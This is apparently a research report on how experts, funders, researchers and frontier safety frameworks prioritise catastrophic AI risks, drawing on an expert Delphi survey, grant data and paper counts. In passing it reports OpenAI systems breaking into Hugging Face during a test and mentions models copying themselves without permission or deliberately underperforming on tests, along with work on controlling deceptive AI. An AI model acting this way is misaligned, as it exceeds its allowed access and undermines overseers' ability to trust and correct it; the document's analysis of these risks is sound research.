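On average, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10% and all 24 above 5%. The table lists eight of the 24 risks and how many experts said they knew enough to rate each one. "Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems have abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception or weapons design, whoever or whatever uses them. "Misalignment" means that AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human goals.

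| Risk | Experts | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 7% |
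| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | above 11% | 11% |

PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports the figures of 17% for environmental harm and 7% for false information. Experts rated every risk as less severe with mitigation, so the figure for inequality and unemployment, which was 11% with mitigation, must have been higher without it.

Mitigation more than halved the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and countries to release unsafe systems to stay ahead. It cut the chance by about two fifths for power centralisation and by less than a third for environmental harm. One expert thought a little coordination could ease competition between companies, which might jointly own an insurer that set minimum safety standards for all of them. Another expected mitigation to do little about power centralisation,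 because the usual measures address safety rather than competition, and antitrust cases move slowly.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have fallen further than others because they are easier to reduce, because work on them is already under way, or because they started higher and had further to fall. The last reason can't explain why competitive dynamics fell by more than power centralisation, which started higher. The survey results can't distinguish between the other two, and the survey had no questions about what any mitigation would cost.

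The experts also judged AI users and people affected by AI decisions to be highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and the companies that supply computing power and data to be among the least vulnerable. They gave most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert objected that holding regulators responsible for AI fraud is like holding judges responsible for crime. The experts considered information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors of the economy.

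### Why the order of the top risks means little

The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information. The first three each scored 3.49 on the five-point scale, power centralisation 3.47 and false information 3.44. This 0.05-point spread is much smaller than the effect of mitigation, which lowered the average severity of individual risks by 0.36 to 0.53 points.

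The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more between risks, but they are also imprecise. The 95% interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, which includes the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. These intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't account for the possibility that such experts collectively overestimate or underestimate the risks.

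Ranking by average severity is also odd, because each level on the financial scale is roughly 100 times worse than the one below, but the average treats the steps as equal. A risk with equal odds of causing level 3 or level 4 harm averages 3.5. So does a risk with a 62.5% chance of catastrophe and negligible harm otherwise. The first can't cost more than $10 billion, while the second has an expected cost of at least $62.5 billion.

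This explains why false information is in the top five. Experts gave it a lower chance of catastrophe than misalignment or environmental harm, but its average also reflects the chance of lesser harms. It would drop out of the top five if the risks were ranked by the chance of catastrophe alone. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) incorrectly presents the five as the risks with the highest probabilities of catastrophe.

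Different experts also rated different risks, because each rated severity only in areas they claimed to know. Thirty-four judged environmental harm and 125 judged misalignment, and few can have compared the two directly. People may choose a specialty because it worries them, or grow more worried the longer they study it. If specialists in one field are more easily alarmed than those in another, the ranking will partly reflect that. The researchers had a good reason for this design, because someone who studies data centres may know very little about deceptive AI, but it makes comparisons between risks less reliable than estimates for each risk on its own.

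Some categories also overlap, as dangerous capabilities does with weapons and cyberattacks, and some risks cause others. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calling competitive dynamics an "instrumental risk that creates other risks". A reckless release driven by competition that ended in a cyberattack might therefore raise the estimates for all three categories.

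The chances of catastrophe from individual risks should not be combined into an overall figure. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but the risks are far from independent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining them.

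### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

Axios begins its report with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. Readers may take the 21% estimate as a forecast of mass death because Axios doesn't give the survey's full definition until later. Under that definition, a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to qualify.

Experts' comments suggest that some gave the financial threshold a lot of weight and that they interpreted it differently. One wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already far exceed the catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, apparently dividing $100 billion by the survey's five years. This interpretation adds up losses from many attacks, so an expert who was thinking of a single enormous attack would have been answering a different question.

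Averaging such answers can give a figure that hardly anyone believes. Suppose a fifth of the panel thought ordinary losses were certain to reach the threshold for catastrophe, while everyone else was thinking of a sudden disaster and gave it a 1% chance. The average would be 20.8%, close to the survey's figure for weapons and cyberattacks. The panel's answers may not have split this way, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

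The threshold is even stranger for economic harm. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would be $100 billion. That would meet the survey's definition of a catastrophe even if AI left society much better off overall. The rubric counted losses but not gains, and it didn't specify whether experts should compare the outcome with a world without AI.

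Power centralisation needs similar care, because the survey's definition covered unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as the capture of extreme and lasting control by a small group. One expert based part of their estimate on large firms squeezing out valuable start-ups, and another on the growing share of the American stock market held by its ten largest companies. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of an AI-assisted coup. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is just as broad. It includes computer crime, autonomous weapons and engineered pathogens, so a donor can't use the 21% to decide between cybersecurity and biosecurity.

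Saeri and colleagues note that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks, and they cite guidelines for American dams. The comparison is only partly fair, because a dam engineer estimates the chance that a particular structure will fail and drown the people below it, while the survey's catastrophe could be an accumulation of financial losses and its probabilities are averages of personal judgement. The researchers call 10% a convenient reference point and say that small changes to the rubric could move individual risks across it. Even if the experts overestimated the probabilities tenfold, some of these risks would still be around 2%, which is high for a disaster that kills a million people, if the experts had deaths in mind.

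The lower estimates are more doubtful. Even with mitigation, experts gave every risk, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. People dividing 100 points among five categories may be reluctant to give the last one zero, particularly when it covers outcomes as varied as a million deaths, a financial crash and a worldwide loss of privacy.

### What worries the experts most

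The researchers also asked every expert to choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the five years. This time people could choose from the whole list, whatever their specialty. The leading choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts)
- power centralisation (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence at scale (22.1%)
- loss of a shared reality (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

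Only slightly more than a quarter of the experts chose the most popular risk, about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if every expert had picked three at random. The experts did not agree on a list of top priorities that donors or governments could follow.

Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities rank near the top on both measures, which makes their position more credible. The most conspicuous difference is for overreliance on AI, which ranks 8th among concerns but only 20th for severity. The severity rubric probably explains part of this gap. None of its ten kinds of harm covers lost skills, emotional dependence or weaker judgement, so experts had to express these as deaths, financial losses or damaged rights. One expert who chose overreliance described a silent erosion of judgement that becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend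 on AI. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the rubric may leave out some of what experts care about, but also that vivid risks may stand out to people who don't specialise in them.

Some experts considered more than severity when they chose. One picked loss of human agency partly because they expected it to be badly neglected during the years when people could still do the most about it. Another left out privacy breaches and similar risks, although they are highly probable, because governments and companies were likely to deal with them soon. These experts were estimating something closer to the marginal value of more work on each risk. Others named what frightened them, and the published percentages combine both kinds of answer.

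The rubric was weakest on harm to AI systems, which it didn't cover. The instructions told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights to AI, but many couldn't do so consistently. One expert was almost certain that there was nothing to worry about, but added that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might quickly exceed that of all factory farming. Another was mainly worried about people making foolish decisions because they wrongly believed that an AI system had feelings. The first concern is about harm to AI systems and the second is about harm to humans, so an average of the two experts' ratings has no clear meaning. Saeri and colleagues say that the low ratings for this risk should not count as a judgement that it is unimportant.

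### Forecasters' much lower figures

Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates that look very different. In the best known, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject specialists and skilled forecasters made predictions about humanity's survival and tried to persuade one another. Saeri and colleagues cite its estimate of roughly a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. They also cite tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but these count any catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

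The survey and the higher tournament estimates could both be right, because a disaster that kills 800 million people is less likely than one that kills a million. Nobody knows how quickly the likelihood falls as the death toll rises, but suppose each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster four times less likely. Going from one million deaths to 800 million is not quite three tenfold increases, so the chance falls by a factor of about 56. The survey's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would become just under 0.4%, close to the tournaments' highest figure. To reach their lowest, each tenfold increase would have to make a disaster about 14 times less likely. The estimates would be easier to reconcile if many of the survey's catastrophes were financial losses that killed nobody.

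The studies differ in their participants as well as their thresholds. Some tournament participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, whereas the Delphi panel consisted of specialists whose forecasting hadn't been tested in this way. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, perhaps because they exaggerate the importance of their subject, or because they understand dangers that generalists underrate. Superforecasters' record on elections and wars a year or two away doesn't show which explanation is right for unprecedented events, because the outcomes that would settle it haven't happened yet. The Delphi team chose specialists because they doubted that generalists could tell 24 technical categories apart.

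Saeri and colleagues take some reassurance from forecasting platforms, whose estimates they found to be within an order of magnitude of their own. This is weak support, because even estimates of 20% and 2% agree by that standard, and the platform question they cite uses different thresholds from the survey. Its threshold of 1,000 deaths is far lower than the survey's, and its threshold of a $200 billion loss is higher.

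The Forecasting Research Institute's newer *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares AI with other global threats. The median expert attributes 67% of all global catastrophic risk to AI if AI capabilities progress rapidly, but about 30% if they progress slowly. Forecasters who gave a high share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave a lower share thought that the other threats remained substantial on their own. As with the MIT categories, the shares depend heavily on classification. If a war begins for ordinary reasons but armies fight it with AI, one forecaster may count it as an AI catastrophe and another may not. These shares could help a donor decide how much to spend on AI risks rather than on pandemics or nuclear war, but not how to divide the money among AI risks.

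Experts' opinions may also have changed since the Delphi panel finished in November 2025, for example because OpenAI's systems broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This shows how widespread concern has become, but not which dangers the researchers are concerned about.

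### What the public would put first

The Delphi panel judged ordinary users and the public to be among the people most at risk, but only specialists voted, and the public's priorities could well be different. The list of harms drawn from Reddit comments allows a rough comparison. It includes addiction, which is close to overreliance, the experts' 8th-ranked concern, but it omits power centralisation, which they ranked 2nd.

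This comparison can show which risks people discuss, but not how they would rank them if shown all 24. Reddit users aren't a representative sample, and people seldom comment on risks they have never heard of. A fair comparison would give the public and the experts the same definitions and ask both groups to choose three risks from the same list.

Even then, a difference between experts and the public wouldn't show that the public was mistaken. Experts are more likely to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but they have no special authority on how much a lost livelihood matters compared with a small chance of dictatorship. A survey that combines deaths, money and rights in one score depends on such judgements.

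### Using these estimates to divide effort

The Delphi results are most useful as evidence against the claim that a risk is too minor to deserve attention. The experts rated power centralisation in the same range as weapons and cyberattacks, and misalignment and environmental harm only slightly lower. Anyone who wants to leave one of these risks out of a research programme or a law needs a reason other than that experts consider it trivial. For environmental harm, the reason might be that only 34 people rated it, or that climate policy already covers most of the problem.

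The results are much less useful for deciding exactly how to divide attention among the 24 risks. The highest estimated chance of catastrophe under business as usual was little more than four times the lowest. Staffing varies more, by a factor of ten or more according to 80,000 Hours' estimates. If the survey's figures measured importance well, returns to effort were logarithmic, and the risks were equally tractable, extra work would usually do more good on the risks with fewer people working on them.

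But the survey groups all outcomes above its top threshold into one category, from a $100 billion loss to human extinction. Misalignment and environmental harm each have about a 17% chance of reaching that category. In a hypothetical example, if every environmental catastrophe killed one million people, the expected toll would be 170,000 deaths. If misalignment had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, that alone would add up to 80 million expected deaths, about 470 times as many, and the two risks could still have the same score. Someone who gives great weight to extinction can't tell from the survey whether the real difference is large or small.

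Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe were lower in the mitigation scenario, by nearly ten percentage points for competitive dynamics and seven for power centralisation. These reductions don't measure tractability, because nobody knows how much money, law or diplomacy each expert was assuming. A funder's next million dollars may be better spent on a one-point reduction that needs a small team of lawyers than on a ten-point reduction that needs a treaty between rival powers. Saeri and colleagues propose a further expert study of how effective and tractable particular mitigations are. To help a funder choose, that study would have to specify each mitigation and its budget, and cover narrower harms than "weapons and cyberattacks".

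## Where do the money, researchers and papers go?

The experts in the Delphi survey gave misalignment, power centralisation, and weapons and cyberattacks fairly similar chances of causing a catastrophe. Donors and researchers divide their effort among these risks much less evenly. The exact split is hard to measure because donors seldom sort their grants by risk and many researchers publish outside the conferences that are easiest to count.

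### The main donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest donor. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

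Coefficient gave its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be deceptive, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

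Other donors include the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates the giving of 13 funders. These six expect to give the most in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Interests in AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
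| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical safety, policy, fieldbuilding |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Biological and cyber defences, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Frontier AI; mostly advises large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
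| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Safety and governance in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly existential risk from AI |

Manifund's figure for Coefficient in 2025 is higher than Coefficient's own because Manifund added up two public grant lists, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks.

The estimates for all 13 funders total about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, although Manifund warns that some money is counted twice, for example when one funder gives to another. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Moskovitz also provides $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round.

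When one organisation makes most of the funding decisions, a small budget for a risk is weaker evidence that work on it isn't worthwhile. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on its work, so a risk may get little money because nobody there has had time to look for projects.

### Spending by risk

Biosecurity is the one area for which Coefficient gives separate yearly totals: $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by early September. In both 2024 and 2025, it committed five to six times as much to its AI work. The single grant to Resolution is about as large as all of Coefficient's biosecurity giving in 2026 up to early September. Biosecurity money also protects people from pathogens that have nothing to do with AI, and some of the AI money may help stop models from giving advice on weapons, so the biosecurity and AI totals don't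 show how funding is divided between two AI risks.

Public records don't allow a full breakdown of funding by risk. By 1 November, Coefficient's online lists showed about $287 million in 2026 grants from its two relevant funds, less than a third of what it expected to commit that year. Manifund found that the lists omitted the grants to Resolution and Redwood. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but had not published the recipients by November.

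Even a complete list of grants would not show which risks much of the money is meant to address. Most of the grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* are for general support, which an organisation can spend on any of its work. For example, the Technology and Security Policy Center at RAND, an American research institute, was due to receive $1.02 million, but the record doesn't show which risks it would study. The $2.25 million for two biosecurity groups, SecureBio and SecureDNA, is easier to classify. SecureDNA screens orders for synthetic DNA. Together, the two groups' grants made up about 7% of the round.

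For other risks there are only scattered examples:

- **AI welfare and interacting AI systems.** Macroscopic names both among its priorities, and Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and other funders offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of systems with many AI agents.
- **Power concentration.** The GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German investor launched in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, lists it alongside loss of control, cybersecurity and CBRN weapons. It also lists the gradual effects of AI on human development and social behaviour.
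- **Economic harm.** The OpenAI Foundation is developing a separate programme on AI's economic effects, and Epoch AI is using part of its new money to study the economics of AI.

Some relevant money never appears in lists of AI safety grants. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes a $60 million study of regular cash payments, run by OpenResearch, a laboratory that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped fund. The study followed 3,000 lower-income people for three years. About a third received $1,000 a month and the rest $50. The study cost almost as much as SFF's main round in 2026. But it tested how payments affect poorer households, and the effects may differ for a lawyer or programmer whose profession had disappeared.

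Other grants concern AI but do little about its risks. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American non-profits to explore how AI can help them provide services, art and local journalism. Counting this money as funding for work on societal risk would make that category look much better funded than it is.

New organisations may follow the existing pattern. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, which offers up to $200 million, possibly more, to people starting AI safety organisations, automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A founder who wanted to study a slow loss of skills or a decline in junior jobs would have to show how it could lead to catastrophe, or find other funding.

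### What SFF's Freedom and Fairness tracks fund

At first glance, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) seems to put half its money into preventing concentrated power. Its main round has three tracks, each with its own evaluators. The Freedom Track covers ways to avoid concentrations of authority in governments, companies or elsewhere, and ways AI could make people freer. The Fairness Track covers ways to use AI to empower people who have little power now. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that the political left and right tend to champion different values, so a single panel that needed a consensus might neglect both freedom and fairness.

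SFF planned to spend between $2 million and $4 million on each of these two tracks in 2026. The result was very different:

| Source of recommendation | Planned | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Track evaluators | $2–4 million | $31.2 million |
| Main Track evaluators | $10–20 million | $13.5 million |
| Fairness Track evaluators | $2–4 million | $8.0 million |
| Average of all evaluators | No figure | $10.4 million |

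These amounts show who recommended the grants, not what the grants were for. Each evaluator estimates how much good each additional amount of money would do for each applicant, and the donors decide how much weight to give each evaluator. Evaluators in any track can support any eligible applicant, so the Freedom Track's large total shows that its evaluators had a lot of influence over the round.

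The 2025 round shows that the track names can be misleading. Freedom Track evaluators recommended $14 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million, and those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.7 million. The largest Freedom Track recommendation, $1.56 million, was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Forethought Research, whose subjects include AI-enabled coups, received $103,000 from the whole round, including only $6,000 from the Freedom Track. The labels on the applications are a better guide than the evaluators' tracks, but applicants chose those labels and could request attention from both specialist panels.

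### Money from governments, companies and AI fortunes

Governments became large funders of AI safety in 2023. Britain announced £100 million for the body that became its AI Security Institute, and Canada later set aside C$50 million over five years for a similar institute. These are programme budgets, so adding them to lists of individual grants would mix money promised with money spent.

Some funds also combine public and private money. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for independent research, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. According to Manifund's bulletin,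 this fund appears to be winding down.

The biggest gap in these records is AI companies' spending on their own staff. A company that employs a team to test its models for cyberattack risks, or to study how they reason, may spend more than an outside donor without making any grants. Banks and security firms also pay for defences against AI-assisted attacks. Grant lists therefore understate work on risks that businesses have their own reasons to reduce, and are more complete for risks that few businesses would pay to address, such as those to AI welfare.

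The amount available could soon increase enormously. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates that two AI companies' stock-market listings could bring in $40 billion a year. That would be more than 20 times the total for Manifund's 13 funders in 2026, and even a tenth of it would more than double their giving. Coefficient is also preparing for a surge in donations but says nobody knows how much will come or when.

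Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public. But Chen asks what would happen to the field if AI companies lost most of their value, and suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth in AI. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in 2025, partly to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest. This protects them from the charge of profiting personally, but their giving may still depend on how well the companies whose risks it is meant to reduce do financially.

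### How many people work on each risk

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, and tens on each of many other AI risks. If 50 people work on one of these, the logarithmic model supports the 20-to-1 split only if alignment and control have 20 times the weight. Someone who thinks misaligned AI could well kill everyone may accept that ratio. The experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe don't support it on their own, because they were about the same for power centralisation and misalignment.

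The estimate of 1,000 people may also be going out of date. Coefficient's expected commitments for 2026 equal about $1 million per person. Much of this money covers several years and pays for computing, but it also pays for hiring. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, had made 1,276 grants to people and projects by 1 November, nearly all of them in 2026. It also lists new projects it would like someone to start, and in November all ten were in biosecurity. Growth on this scale could change a field of a few dozen people within a year, but would have much less effect on a field of 1,000.

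### Papers at AI conferences

Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 conference papers and found that those on safety rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the growth came after 2023. The share on AI ethics, which includes discrimination and privacy, stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety overtook ethics in 2025.

Part of the thirteenfold increase probably comes from how the researchers defined safety. They counted work on resisting attacks as safety when it concerned large language models, but as reliability when it concerned a narrow image classifier. As the field moved from image classifiers to language models, similar research would have moved into the safety category. The definition can't explain the whole increase, because alignment research grew too, but people's priorities may have changed less than the figure suggests.

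The two categories together show which subjects dominate:

| Main subject | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 |
| Privacy | 949 |
| Interpretability | 761 |
| Red-teaming | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Misinformation and public discourse | 187 |
| Labour and data work | 58 |
| Environmental and societal impact | 33 |
| Safety of multiple AI agents | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
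| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| AI control | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |
| AI welfare | 1 |

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 35% of safety papers. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended, together make up 72%. Scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk total 28 papers, and Silva and Oduro contrast this number with the field's public warnings of catastrophe.

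The 28 papers are far from all the research that bears on catastrophe, since better interpretability could help people detect a deceptive model and alignment training could make deception less likely. But alignment training has nearly 200 times as many papers as control, the study of ways to prevent damage even when alignment fails. These conferences have therefore published very little on what to do if alignment training doesn't work.

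The classification seems reliable enough for comparisons this large. A second language model agreed with the first on 98% of decisions about whether a paper belonged in either safety or ethics. The two models agreed less often on whether safety or ethics was central to the paper. One of the researchers checked 34 papers on which they disagreed and sided with the original model on 29. But the models read only titles and abstracts, so a paper that discusses biological weapons only in its main text wouldn't appear under that heading.

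### Where researchers publish the rest

The conference count misses most of the places where people publish work on catastrophic risks. Silva and Oduro excluded preprints, journals, workshops and industry reports. They also excluded the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where one would expect to find many tests of dangerous capabilities. AI companies describe their tests of new models in their own reports, and policy institutes publish studies of treaties or military AI on their websites.

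One search of preprints found 3,813 papers on AI safety in 2025, about three times as many as Silva and Oduro found at conferences that year. The search used keywords and a different definition, so the gap doesn't measure how much research is missing from the conferences, but it does show that a count of accepted papers is too narrow to settle whether a subject is neglected.

Secrecy may explain the shortage of biosecurity papers. Research on AI welfare doesn't need to be secret, but the philosophers who do it usually publish in journals that this count leaves out, as do economists who study unemployment and lawyers who study executive power. The count is therefore much stronger evidence of what machine-learning researchers study than of what scholars in general study. The shortage of papers from machine-learning researchers is more worrying for a risk such as scheming, because studying it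 requires experiments on models.

### Money and papers rarely arrive together

A risk can attract a lot of research before it gets any grants, or the other way round. A catalogue of 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026 records only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability. Yet preprints on the subject rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict at the field's average ratio of papers to money. In governance, publications lagged behind grants, which rose from $0.4 million a year in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023.

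These gaps partly reflect what the catalogue covered. Its 79 individual grants exclude the salaries that Anthropic and other companies pay to interpretability researchers, and it recorded a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, separately. Governance specialists often write reports for officials, which a search for preprints won't find. So interpretability may have received far more money, and governance specialists may have produced far more publications, than the comparison suggests.

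The figures for testing AI models have a similar problem. The catalogue lists no itemised grants for evaluations before 2024, then almost $97 million, nearly all of it within two years. About two thirds of this comes from counting the budgets of the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, and money from the European Union's AI Office, as spending on evaluations, although those bodies also do other work.

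The catalogue's compiler also warned that the number of recorded events depends on how thoroughly someone looked for them. Records for recent years came from detailed searches of original documents, while much of the early history came from retrospectives. The compiler also widened the keyword searches several times, which made some subjects appear to grow faster than they did. It is plausible that grants and papers have no steady relationship, because a grant takes years to produce research and companies can pay for research without grants. But a ratio of 37 to 1 implies more precision than these counts support.

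Neither funding nor the number of conference papers is enough on its own to judge how neglected a subject is. A donor who saw only $1 million for interpretability might fund it without realising that it was the most crowded subject at the conferences. Someone who counted only papers would find just two on AI control, and might not know that Redwood, which specialises in it, was about to receive more than $70 million.

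### What people foresee and what goes wrong

Another way to look for blind spots is to compare the risks people write about with harms that have already happened. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 461,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, from Hugging Face in July 2024. They compared the risks in these cards with 967 risks from an earlier version of the MIT repository and 869 incidents that volunteers had collected from news reports by January 2025.

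The results below use the seven MIT domains, with two of them combined:

| Kind of risk or harm | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, or AI system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
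| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly wrote about biased or faulty outputs, which they can observe when they test a model. Malicious use made up only 4% of the risks in model cards, though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. The evidence is much stronger for developers than for researchers, who devoted 17% of their list to malicious use, not far below its 22% share of incidents.

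The figure for developers also depends heavily on copied text. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates of others. Rao and colleagues included the duplicates when they calculated these shares. If 1,000 people adapt a popular model and keep its original warning about bias, that warning counts 1,000 times, even if none of them thought about bias. It may be more revealing that most cards with a risk section contained only the blank template.

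Incident counts are a poor guide to severity because they weight every incident equally. A warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers counts the same as an image search for "CEO" in which the first female result was a Barbie doll. News reports also favour sudden events with identifiable victims. Rao and colleagues accept that slow social harms may be missing from the news because they are harder to trace, and regard researchers' interest in these harms as forward-looking.

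Power centralisation and unfair distribution of AI's benefits together make up about 4% of the researchers' list and at most 0.3% of the developers'. A developer who uploads a small translation model has little reason to mention these risks. The companies building the most powerful systems have much more reason to, but the Hugging Face cards come mainly from other developers, so they show little about which risks those companies watch for.

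## Which risks do company policies and laws single out?

The companies building the most powerful models publish frontier safety frameworks that set out the dangers they watch for. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the 12 frameworks that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Companies began writing them voluntarily, but California and the European Union now attach legal duties to them. The choice of risks therefore affects which tests a company runs and what a regulator can punish.

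### From a capability to a safeguard

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the 12 policies share: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of the model's files against theft, measures against misuse, and conditions for halting a release.

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first names a capability, such as helping with biological research, and works out how it could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then sets a threshold for the capability. A model has "High" biological capability if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what that person could do with the tools available in 2021.

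Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests that cover the stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to spreading the agent. It decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached the threshold. It may then order slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. Criminals may find ways to get more out of a model than the testers did, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what the model can do. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

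OpenAI requires strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a model with High capability. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous pathogen. At that point, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had Critical capability, the higher threshold for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave this as one reason for urgently strengthening the company's monitoring and containment of models during training. The threshold gave staff grounds to act before anyone had used the model in an attack.

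### Risks without a threshold

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The path to harm must be plausible, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe by the company's definition. The outcome must also be one that people could not have achieved with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

A severe risk can fail these criteria. In 2025, for example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats off its main list, partly because it can't fully study the development of nuclear weapons without classified information. It also cited physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material. These threats became one of five "research categories", which also cover capabilities such as a model's ability to copy itself without permission or deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI studies these categories but has not set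 High and Critical thresholds for them.

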